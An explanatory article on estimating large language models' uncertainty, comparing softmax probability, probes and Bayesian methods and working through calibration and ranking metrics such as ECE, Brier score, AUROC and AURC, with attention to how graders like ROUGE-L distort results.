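# Uncertainty estimation for large language models: probes and Bayesian methods compared with softmax probability

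## What is being estimated when a language model's uncertainty is measured?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, producing an answer to a question one small piece at a time. Its answers are equally fluent whether they are right or wrong. Uncertainty estimation gives each answer a number for how likely it is to be wrong, so that a person or program can decide whether to accept, check or discard it. Asking the model how sure it is is not enough. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that stated 100% confidence in a wrong answer about the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica.

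The uncertainty measure that takes the least computation is the probability the model gave to its chosen answer, which it already calculates when answering. Some researchers think they can do better by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Others use Bayesian methods, which replace the model's fixed weights (the numbers set by training) with a probability distribution over weights, and measure how much the answer changes with the weights drawn. All of these methods use the same computation at different points, as a single question can show.

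### From a question to four probabilities

An example is the question "Which planet has the shortest day?" with the options A. Mars, B. Jupiter, C. Earth and D. Saturn. The right answer is B, because Jupiter rotates once in just under ten hours and Saturn takes a little longer.

The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to each vector, computed from the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states is a list of 4,096 numbers.

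To predict the next token, the model takes the hidden state of the last token after the last layer and multiplies it by one more matrix. The result is a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 of them in Llama's case. For this question only four matter. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

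With made-up logits the sum goes like this.

| Option | Logit $z$ | $e^{z}$ | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A. Mars | 1 | 2.718 | 0.087 |
| B. Jupiter | 3 | 20.086 | 0.644 |
| C. Earth | 0 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| D. Saturn | 2 | 7.389 | 0.237 |

The exponentials add up to 31.193. With greedy decoding, the model always takes the most likely token, so it prints "B". The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.644.

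The softmax runs over the whole vocabulary, so tokens other than the option letters get a little of the probability. Some evaluators rescale the probabilities of the four letters to sum to one. Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, ran four small open models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and simply took the token with the highest probability as the answer.

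Information is lost between the hidden state and the printed answer. Adding 5 to all four logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the size of the logits cannot be recovered from the probabilities. The printed "B" looks the same whether its probability was 0.644 or 0.999. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this as an ordering in which the final hidden state determines the token probabilities, but the token probabilities do not determine the hidden state. Any information about an error in the softmax probabilities is therefore already in the activations, which may also contain more. This is the basic argument for probes, but it does not guarantee that the extra information concerns correctness, or that a small classifier with limited training data will find it.

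### The probability that this answer is wrong

Write $x$ for the question, $\theta$ for the model's weights, $\hat{y}$ for the answer that the model gives and $y^*$ for the right one. The target is

$$P(\hat{y} \neq y^* \mid x, \theta).$$

Papers define "uncertainty" differently. Liang and colleagues use it only for the spread of the model's predictions, which has no right or wrong value, and use "confidence" for the belief that a particular answer is correct. Shorinwa and colleagues treat the two terms as mostly interchangeable. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) defines uncertainty as the instability of a model's confidence over many trials.

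Suppose a model gives the four possible answers to one question probabilities of 0.64, 0.36, 0 and 0, and those to another question 0.64, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12. The MSP is 0.64 for both, but the entropy, a standard measure of spread, is about 0.65 for the first and 1.05 for the second. Only data on right and wrong answers can show which question the model is more likely to get wrong.

The model's weights are fixed and greedy decoding gives the correct answer, "B", every time, so the estimated probability of error depends on what information the estimator uses. If it uses only the maximum softmax probability (MSP), an MSP of 0.644 implies that about 36 in 100 of the model's answers with that MSP are wrong. A probe uses a hidden state instead, so it groups the same questions differently and may put this answer's risk of error at 10%. Both estimates can be correct for their groups. Calibration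 measures whether the estimated error rates match the real ones, and discrimination measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Who decides that an answer is wrong

Testing any estimator requires answers marked right or wrong. Probes also need these marks, called correctness labels, for training. Labeling multiple-choice answers is trivial, since it only requires comparing the chosen letter with the answer key.

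Free-text answers are harder to grade. If the answer key has "Jupiter" and a model writes "Jupiter, at just under ten hours", a strict string comparison would mark the answer wrong. Simple graders instead count overlapping words, usually with ROUGE, while others use a second model to judge whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing.

The choice of grader changes the results. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen-3-8B answer short-answer questions from TriviaQA (general trivia), SciQ (science) and PopQA (obscure people and things). They then trained probes on labels from three graders: ROUGE, AlignScore (a learned measure of factual consistency) and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite acting as a judge. The judge's labels consistently produced the probes that best separated right answers from wrong. However, a judge also makes mistakes,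 and a probe trained on its labels can learn them. Liang and colleagues complain that papers often leave the grading rule implicit and that the field compares their results anyway. A small gap between two published scores may therefore come from the grader rather than the estimator.

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but the resulting labels do not measure knowledge. A model that guesses blindly among four options is right a quarter of the time, and each lucky guess is labeled correct. The correct estimate of the probability of error for a blind guess is therefore 0.75, not 1. The labels also include any errors in the answer key.

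### Missing knowledge, bad questions and loose wording

Researchers usually divide the reasons an answer might be wrong into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The standard introduction to these terms for machine learning is *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019). Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. When Shorinwa and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2, it answered 6 instead of 5, an error that more training on the right material would fix. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data, and more training does not help. Shorinwa and colleagues give the example of tomorrow's temperature, but with language models an underspecified question is the more common case. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which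 has no single answer until somebody names the sport.

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes a practical test for whether a model's uncertainty comes from an ambiguous question. The test samples ten answers, rewrites the question to remove the ambiguity, and samples again. If the new answers disagree much less, the ambiguity was probably the cause.

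Bayesian methods have a formula for the split. Given a probability distribution over the weights $\theta$, the total entropy $H$ of the prediction divides into two terms:

$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I[y; \theta \mid x]$$

The first term is the average entropy within each setting of the weights, and people read it as aleatoric uncertainty. The second, the mutual information between answer and weights, measures how much the settings disagree, and people read it as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the only possible answers are Jupiter and Saturn, and two settings of the weights fit the training data equally well. If one gives Jupiter a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the average probability is 0.5 and the total entropy is 0.693, of which 0.325 is the average entropy within each setting and 0.368 is disagreement. If both settings give Jupiter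 0.5, the average probability and total entropy are unchanged but the disagreement is zero, so the averaged probability cannot distinguish the two cases. The main reason to use a Bayesian method is that an ordinary model has only one setting of its weights, so the second term can't be computed from it.

The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not very firm. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that neither term has a precise definition, because what counts as reducible depends on what counts as knowledge. Liang and colleagues note that two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate when a second is added, in which case what looked like noise was a lack of knowledge. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty, the mutual-information term and "the part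 that vanishes with more training data", cannot both hold in general. Its counterexample is an uncertainty that remains after any amount of data from the setting where the model will be used, but disappears after one observation of a different kind. Abbasli and colleagues found the two components so hard to separate in practice in language models that they use the distinction only as an approximation.

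The target is whether an answer is wrong, whatever the source of the uncertainty. But distinguishing between sources helps explain some failures. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that models tend to commit to one reading of an ambiguous question and answer it with apparent confidence, so their uncertainty scores are lower than for ordinary wrong answers. When a question has several valid answers, however, correct answers get uncertainty scores that seem too high.

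In free text, a model can word the same answer in several ways, which splits the answer's probability across different strings. For example, a model might give "Jupiter" a probability of 0.30, "The planet Jupiter" 0.20 and "It's Jupiter" 0.15. The most likely string has a probability of only 0.30, although the three strings give the same answer and total 0.65. Semantic entropy addresses this by grouping sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread.

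Multiple choice removes variation in phrasing more crudely, because every phrasing of "Jupiter" becomes the letter B. Dakhmouche and colleagues chose the format to measure uncertainty about facts without uncertainty about meaning and phrasing mixed in. Removing this variation can make some methods fail. Liang and colleagues tested INSIDE, an estimator that samples several answers and measures how much their hidden states differ, and found that it fell to chance level on MMLU because the samples produced nearly identical hidden states. An ambiguous question is still ambiguous in multiple-choice format, although the options often hint at the intended reading.

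### What each kind of estimator needs

The families differ in what they must be able to see, and this decides who can use them.

| What it uses | Example | Cost | On a closed model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output probabilities | MSP | Almost nothing beyond the answer itself | Only if the vendor returns them |
| Activations | Probe; Bayesian output layer | Labelled answers and a short training run, then usually one pass per question | No |
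| Weights | Bayesian version of a small trainable add-on; several separately trained models | Training, then usually several passes per question | No |
| Repeated samples | Semantic entropy | Often about ten generations per question, plus comparing them | Yes |
| Stated confidence | Asking for a percentage | A few extra tokens | Yes |

Researchers call a method black-box if it uses only the model's text and white-box if it needs the model's internals. Token probabilities are harder to classify. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) classifies them as white-box, while Liang and colleagues put them in a separate gray-box class. For someone using a model through a paid API, the label matters less than whether the API returns the probabilities.

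The main effort in building a probe is labelling answers as correct or incorrect, and published experiments differ widely in how many labels they use. Srey and colleagues found that a probe became useful at around 128 to 256 labelled answers and improved only modestly after that. Dakhmouche and colleagues trained on 99,842 questions. The MSP uses no correctness labels, so comparing it with a probe trained on about 100,000 of them reflects the difference in labelled data as well as the difference in method. Sampling also avoids the labels but requires extra computation for every question.

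Methods that treat the weights as uncertain are the most demanding. Abbasli and colleagues judge that full Bayesian neural networks and ensembles of separately trained networks do not scale to large language models. Bayesian methods for these models therefore usually place a distribution over only a small part of the network's weights, such as a final layer or a LoRA adapter (a small pair of trainable matrices added to a frozen weight matrix).

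Stated confidence is the easiest to get. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists two forms of it, numbers and hedging phrases. It is also hard to rely on. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) recorded it for four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, and it did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number.

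A user of a closed model can therefore ask the model how confident it is, sample repeatedly, and read the MSP if the vendor allows it. The user cannot apply probes or Bayesian layers to the closed model directly, but Liang and colleagues list methods that run an open model alongside it and use the open model's activations or logits to predict the closed model's uncertainty.

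## How is an uncertainty estimate judged?

People use an uncertainty score in two ways. Some read it as a probability, so nine in ten answers scored 0.9 should be right. This use depends on calibration. Others only use the score to rank answers and check the most doubtful ones first, which depends on discrimination. An estimator can do well on one and badly on the other.

The families are hard to compare because researchers have tended to evaluate them with different metrics. *The Origins of Stochasticity* lists how published methods were evaluated. Researchers judged all eleven Bayesian methods on the list by calibration, and seven of them by calibration alone. They judged maximum sequence probability and perplexity, two scores computed from token probabilities, only by ranking. Whether a Bayesian method with low calibration error is better than a softmax score with good ranking may therefore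 depend on the metric.

### Scores read as probabilities

Suppose a model has answered ten questions and an estimator has given each answer a confidence.

| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong |

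Six answers are right, while the average confidence is 0.813, so the estimator is overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures by how much. It sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the $n$ answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

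With two bins of five, the top bin has an average confidence of 0.946 and an accuracy of 0.8, a gap of 0.146. The bottom bin has an average confidence of 0.68 and an accuracy of 0.4, a gap of 0.28. The ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.213.

Calibration matters when someone has to weigh the risk of an error against a cost. If a wrong answer costs 60 dollars and a check costs 10, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above one in six, that is, when confidence is below 0.833. A user who relied on the scores in the table would accept the top six answers unchecked. Two of them are wrong, so the user would lose 120 dollars, whereas checking all six would have cost 60.

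The Brier score does without bins. Let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, and let $h_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average squared difference:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - h_i)^2$$

For the ten answers, the Brier score is about 0.253, and lower is better. It suits an estimator whose users lose different amounts from the same mistake, because it is proportional to the avoidable loss averaged over users whose thresholds for accepting an answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

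Negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses the logarithm of the probability that the estimator gave to what happened:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[h_i \ln c_i + (1-h_i)\ln(1-c_i)\big]$$

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) here is 0.766. The wrong answer at 0.95 confidence contributes 3.00 to a total of 7.66. If its confidence were 0.999, it would contribute 6.9. Its contribution to the Brier total would rise only from 0.90 to 1.00. NLL therefore suits cases where one very confident error is worse than several hesitant ones. It is also the usual loss for training a probe.

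Both scores are lowest on average when the estimator reports the true probability, so exaggerating that probability can't improve the average score. ECE lacks this property, as the example will show. Both scores can also be computed over all the answer options instead of over right and wrong. A probe that outputs only the chance that the chosen answer is correct can't be scored that way, because it gives no probabilities for the other options.

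### Scores used to rank

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_i > c_j \mid h_i = 1, h_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_i = c_j \mid h_i = 1, h_j = 0)$$

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answers at 0.99 and 0.97 score higher than all four wrong ones, those at 0.92 and 0.90 score higher than three each, the one at 0.80 scores higher than two, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than one. The right answer therefore scores higher in 17 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.708. AUROC is useful for comparing ways to order a queue for human review before anyone has decided how many answers the reviewers can get through, but it doesn't show where to put the cut-off.

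For a system that may decline to answer, the risk-coverage curve is more direct. Coverage is the share of answers the system keeps, starting from the most confident, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Formally, with the answers sorted from most to least confident, the risk after keeping the top $k$ is

$$R\!\left(\tfrac{k}{n}\right) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-h_i), \qquad \text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R\!\left(\tfrac{k}{n}\right)$$

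| Answers kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate | 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.400 |

An operator who can tolerate one error in five can keep the top five answers and must refer the rest to someone else. The AURC is the average of the error rates in the bottom row, about 0.251. Errors near the top of the list affect it most because they are included in more of those rates. The wrong answer at 0.95 is in eight of the ten, while the one at 0.45 is in only one. If the operator already knows the coverage, the risk at that coverage is more informative than the AURC.

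### Perfect calibration without any information

Two changes to the ten scores show how calibration differs from ranking. The first replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin, so the top five answers all get 0.8 and the bottom five get 0.4. The second gives all ten answers 0.6, the overall accuracy.

| Scores | ECE | AUROC | AURC | Brier | NLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.213 | 0.708 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.766 |
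| Accuracy of the bin | 0 | 0.708 | 0.271 | 0.200 | 0.587 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.240 | 0.673 |

(The AURC for tied scores is the average over random orders within each tie.)

Replacing each score with the accuracy of its bin brings the ECE to zero and leaves the AUROC at 17/24. The AUROC is unchanged by coincidence, and with other data it could have gone up or down. In ten of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer, both answers fall in the same bin. The original scores ordered five of these pairs correctly. The replacement makes all ten ties, and each tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair, so they still contribute five.

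The constant score also has an ECE of zero, but it is useless for choosing which answers to check. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) give the same example in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* to explain why they prefer AURC to ECE. Their title is therefore a little misleading, because AURC depends only on the order of the scores, and a badly calibrated estimator can have an excellent AURC.

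The Brier score and NLL depend on both properties, so bin accuracies do best on them. The constant also does better than the original scores, even though the original scores contain information about which answers are wrong, because their overconfidence hurts them more than their ranking helps. Someone who saw only the Brier scores might discard the original estimator, when it only needs recalibration.

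### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts scores after training so that they match observed accuracy. Replacing each score with the accuracy of its bin is a crude form of recalibration. It produced the perfect ECE above because the adjustment and the test used the same ten labels. A valid test needs one set of labelled answers for the adjustment and a separate set for the test.

Temperature scaling is the method with the fewest numbers to fit. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

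$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and so reduces overconfidence. The most likely option stays the most likely, so the model's answers don't change. The usual way to choose $T$ is to minimise the NLL of the right option on a set of questions with known answers. If $T$ is instead fitted to the model's confidence in its chosen answer, it is enough to know whether that answer was right.

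Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, works on a single score $s$, such as the MSP or its logit. It fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to right-or-wrong marks:

$$P(\text{right} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Platt scaling is logistic regression with one input, while a linear probe has thousands. An MSP with Platt scaling therefore amounts to a very small probe whose only input is the model's own confidence. It is a fairer baseline for a full probe than the raw MSP because it, like the probe, is fitted to correctness labels.

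Isotonic regression assumes no formula and fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the right-or-wrong marks. It goes through the answers in order of confidence and averages neighbours wherever accuracy would otherwise fall. Fitted to the ten answers, it gives 0 to the answer at 0.45, 0.5 to the four from 0.60 to 0.85, 0.667 to the three from 0.90 to 0.95, and 1 to the top two. The values of 0 and 1 show why it needs more labels than the other methods. One wrong answer and two right ones are too little evidence for certainty, and a single new error at a confidence of 0.98 would make the NLL infinite.

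| Method | What it fits | Labels | Order of the answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | One number | The right option, or right-or-wrong marks | Can change with three or more options |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | Right-or-wrong marks | Unchanged if $a$ is positive |
| Isotonic regression | A step function | Right-or-wrong marks, preferably many | Never reversed, but scores can become tied |

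Isotonic regression fits a function that never decreases, so it can't reverse the order of two answers, but it can give them the same score. These ties can change AUROC. On the ten answers, AUROC rises from 17/24 to 19/24 because several pairs in the wrong order become tied and now count as half instead of zero. This gain comes from fitting and testing on the same labels. On new answers, ties may lower AUROC as much as they raise it.

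Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of options within a question. With two options, it also preserves the ranking of questions by MSP, because the MSP then depends only on the difference between two logits, and dividing every difference by the same $T$ preserves their order. With more options, the ranking of questions can change. Suppose one question has option probabilities of 0.62, 0.36, 0.01 and 0.01, and a second has 0.64, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12. A temperature of 2 is equivalent to taking the square root of each probability and rescaling. It lowers the first MSP from 0.62 to 0.496 and the second from 0.64 to 0.435, so the first question now ranks higher. The second MSP falls further because the three 0.12 options together gain more probability than the first question's lower three options. A reported change in AUROC after temperature scaling on four-option questions is therefore not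 necessarily a mistake.

### How the metrics mislead

The ECE of the ten answers depends on how they are binned. One bin gives the same ECE as two, 0.213, because the estimator is overconfident in both halves. Five bins of two answers each give 0.221, and ten bins of one answer each give 0.377. Ten equal-width bins from 0 to 1 give 0.293 if a score on a boundary goes into the upper bin and 0.333 if it goes into the lower one. None of these is the true value, and two papers' ECEs are comparable only if they use the same binning.

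Wide bins also let opposite errors cancel. If half the answers in a bin are overconfident and half underconfident by the same amount, the gap is zero. The same can happen when researchers pool different kinds of cases. Lin and colleagues found that averaging over whole multi-step tasks hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

Narrow bins inflate ECE instead, because each one holds few answers and its observed accuracy is noisy. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. For a perfectly calibrated bin with a confidence of 0.8 and 20 answers, the standard deviation of the observed accuracy is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/20} \approx 0.09$, and the average absolute gap is about 0.07. Ten such bins, with 200 answers in all, would show an ECE of about 0.07 despite perfect calibration. With 2,000 answers in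 the same ten bins, the ECE would be about 0.02. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 in ECE on a few hundred questions may well be due to noise.

Unequal numbers of right and wrong answers make AUROC a poor guide to how a filter will work in practice, because AUROC compares one right answer with one wrong answer, however rare either kind is. Suppose a cut-off catches 80% of the wrong answers and also flags 20% of the right ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the filter flags 500 answers, and 80% of them are wrong. If only 50 are wrong, it flags 230, and about 17% of them are wrong. The AUROC can be the same in both cases, but in the second, people reviewing the flagged answers will spend most of their time on correct ones.

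AUROC's precision is also limited by the size of the smaller group, whether that is the right answers or the wrong ones. If the grader had marked the answer at 0.95 right instead of wrong, AUROC on the ten answers would have been 0.86 instead of 0.71. Even with a test set of 1,000 questions, a model that gets 97% of them right leaves only 30 errors for estimating AUROC.

Correcting for class imbalance during training can also distort a probe's scores. Eusebi and colleagues gave wrong and right answers equal total weight when they trained their probe, a common remedy when errors are rare. With this weighting, if a model is 90% accurate, an answer with the average 10% risk of error gets a score of around 50%. AURC is unaffected because the order of the answers stays the same, but anyone who wants to read the score as a probability has to recalibrate it first.

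Comparing AUROC between models of different accuracy is even riskier, because a less accurate model can have a higher AUROC. If we add ten more questions to the example and the model gets them all wrong, with a confidence of 0.3 each, its accuracy falls from 60% to 30%. Its AUROC rises from 0.71 to 0.92 because the new errors are easy to spot.

AURC moves in the opposite direction in this example, from 0.251 to 0.425, but it is not a clean comparison either. A random ranking has an average AURC equal to the model's error rate, and even a perfect ranking has a minimum AURC, which is 0.113 for ten answers with four errors. Eusebi and colleagues' figures imply that the MSP of Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, has an AURC of about 0.07 on MMLU and 0.02 on CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test. The lower AURC on CosmosQA could be entirely due to easier questions. Some researchers subtract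 the minimum AURC and report the excess. The safest comparison tests different estimators on the same answers from the same model, so that accuracy is the same for all of them.

### Grading free text

All these metrics rely on the right-or-wrong marks being accurate. For free text, a program usually assigns those marks, and some programs make errors that favour particular estimators.

ROUGE-L, the most common lexical grader, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference have in common, in the same order. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, recall is its length divided by the length of the reference, and the F1 score combines the two:

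$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Researchers then count an answer as right if its score passes a threshold. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-examination of methods for detecting wrong answers, used a threshold of 0.3 and gives examples of the resulting errors. One model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied with a twelve-word sentence naming the author and the year 1813. The reference was just "1813", so recall is 1, precision is 1/12, and F1 is 0.15, which means the answer counts as wrong. Another model answered "23 episodes" when asked how many episodes a television season had, and the reference was "24 episodes". One of the two words matches, so F1 is 0.5 and the wrong answer counts as right.

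With a one-word reference, a correct answer of $n$ words scores $2/(n+1)$, so at this threshold it is marked wrong if it has six or more words. The grade then depends largely on length. This distorts the comparison of estimators, because many of their scores also depend on length. For example, the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each below 1, so longer answers tend to get lower probabilities. Because ROUGE-L also marks long answers wrong, this estimator can seem better at predicting correctness than it is.

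Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when grading errors are harmless. Let $a$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the grader's errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty score once true correctness is fixed, their result simplifies to

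$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (a + b - 1)\,(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

With $a = b = 0.9$, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74 and a true 0.70 as 0.66. Both shrink towards 0.5, but the better estimator stays ahead, given enough data. The formula no longer holds if the marking errors depend on something that also affects the score, such as length. An estimator that tends to be confident on answers wrongly marked right, and unconfident on answers wrongly marked wrong, gets an inflated AUROC compared with estimators that lack this tendency.

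They then tested this with eight types of uncertainty method, seven graders, four datasets and four open models of about seven billion parameters. Changing only the grader changed the ranking of the methods. Sequence probability, perplexity (which corrects for length by averaging over tokens) and probes moved the most, so a comparison between a probe and a softmax score on free-text answers can depend on the grader. Two estimators that used only the length of the answer, in tokens or in characters, were competitive under the lexical graders and ranked last under the language-model judges. Four human annotators each marked the same 450 answers. The language-model judges agreed with the annotators most, while several lexical graders showed no agreement with them at the thresholds used in earlier papers.

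*The Illusion of Progress* has the more striking numbers. It covers Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three sets of questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The largest effects came from Mistral when it was told to be brief but given no example answers. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, ROUGE-L marked 7.8% of its answers right and the judge marked 39.0% right. The AUROCs changed accordingly:

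| Mistral on NQ-Open, no examples | AUROC with ROUGE-L | AUROC with judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| EigenScore (how much hidden states differ between samples) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Under ROUGE-L, counting words beat every real method. Semantic entropy ranked last of the four under ROUGE-L but first under the judge. The paper reports a 45.9% drop for perplexity, which is the change divided by the lower score. The drop is 31% of the original score.

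The effect is not this large everywhere. For Llama, perplexity's average score over the three datasets was 0.715 under ROUGE-L and 0.725 under the judge. When Llama was given five sample answers to imitate, the two graders marked similar shares of its NQ-Open answers right, 28.1% and 29.2%, because its answers then had the same form as the references. Mistral's figures stayed further apart, at 20.9% and 35.8%. Lexical grading distorts results most when a model gives wordy answers and the reference answers are short.

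Another experiment isolated the effect of length by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing their content. On NQ-Open, AUROC under ROUGE-L rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four.

This paper's evidence that the judge is the better grader is weaker than it looks. Three people marked 200 Mistral answers, and the judge's agreement with them was 0.723, against 0.142 for ROUGE-L. But the sample was deliberately drawn from answers on which the two graders disagreed, so these figures overstate how much they differ on ordinary answers. The paper also lists the same recall, 0.957, for both graders, which is impossible if they disagreed on every answer. Santilli and colleagues drew their questions at random, so their 450 answers are better evidence.

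The two papers also disagree about whether length is a real sign of error. In *The Illusion of Progress*, wrong answers were longer even when the judge decided which answers were wrong. With five sample answers in the prompt, length alone had a higher average AUROC than perplexity for Mistral (0.693 against 0.635), but a much lower one for Llama (0.671 against 0.784). Wrong answers may be longer partly because the paper counts refusals as errors, and a refusal is usually a full sentence while a normal answer is a word or two. Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when given the five sample answers. Santilli and colleagues asked every model for one complete sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary. Length takes no effort to compute, so any free-text comparison should include it as a baseline.

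Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same language model grades the answers and is also part of the uncertainty method, errors in the grades and in the uncertainty estimates may again be correlated. They recommend checking a judge against human grades before using it on a new task.

Even with accurately marked answers, a benchmark is a poor test of uncertainty estimates if its wrong answers are recognisable from their wording. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) built a baseline that only compares texts, with no access to the model being assessed, and it detected errors almost perfectly on widely used benchmarks. They then tested 22 detection methods on twelve open models under conditions meant to remove such clues, and most of the established methods fell to near chance. The consistent exceptions were two probes trained on hidden states from the upper layers, one of which,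 DRIFT, is their own.

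## How much does the softmax probability already tell?

A softmax score needs no training or correctness labels, so a probe or a Bayesian method is only worth the extra work if it does better. Improving on softmax is harder for multiple-choice questions than for long free text. It is also harder when the score only has to rank answers, because chat models' softmax probabilities are usually too high but still tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

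### Letters or the whole vocabulary

The MSP of 0.644 for the Jupiter question came from a softmax over the four option letters. If other tokens, such as "The" or "Jupiter", together have 20% of the probability over the whole vocabulary, the probability of "B" is 0.644 × 0.8 = 0.515.

The two versions can rank questions differently. Suppose a second question has a letters-only MSP of 0.60 and the letters get 99% of the total probability, so its whole-vocabulary MSP is 0.594. The Jupiter answer ranks above this one on the letters-only score but below it on the whole-vocabulary score, because the whole-vocabulary score mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the format of the reply.

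Researchers compute softmax probabilities over either the answer options alone or the whole vocabulary. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) converts the token probabilities of DeepSeek-v3.2, an open model, into a distribution over the options. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, used the whole vocabulary. They let each model write a short reply, searched it for the first option letter, and took the probability of that token. If they found no answer, they set the maximum softmax probability (MSP) to zero and marked the reply wrong. This makes the MSP look slightly better at predicting errors, because those errors get the lowest possible confidence, but only 0.3% of replies were affected.

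### Maximum logit, entropy and margin

Other scores use the same logits. The maximum logit skips the softmax and is 3 for the Jupiter question. The other two are entropy and the top-two margin, which is the gap between the two most likely options:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \text{margin} = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$$

For the Jupiter question, the entropy is 0.948, out of a maximum of 1.386 for four options, and the margin is 0.644 − 0.237 = 0.407.

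MSP, entropy and margin always rank questions in the same order when there are two options, but their rankings can differ when there are four. Of the two earlier questions with an MSP of 0.64, the one with option probabilities of 0.64, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.12 is more uncertain by entropy, but the one with 0.64, 0.36, 0 and 0 is more uncertain by margin (0.28, compared with 0.52 for the first).

The maximum logit keeps the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards, but ignores the competing options. The loss seems to outweigh the gain. Plaut and colleagues computed both scores for twelve open models, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) had the higher average AUROC for ten of them.

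### Calibrated before post-training, overconfident after

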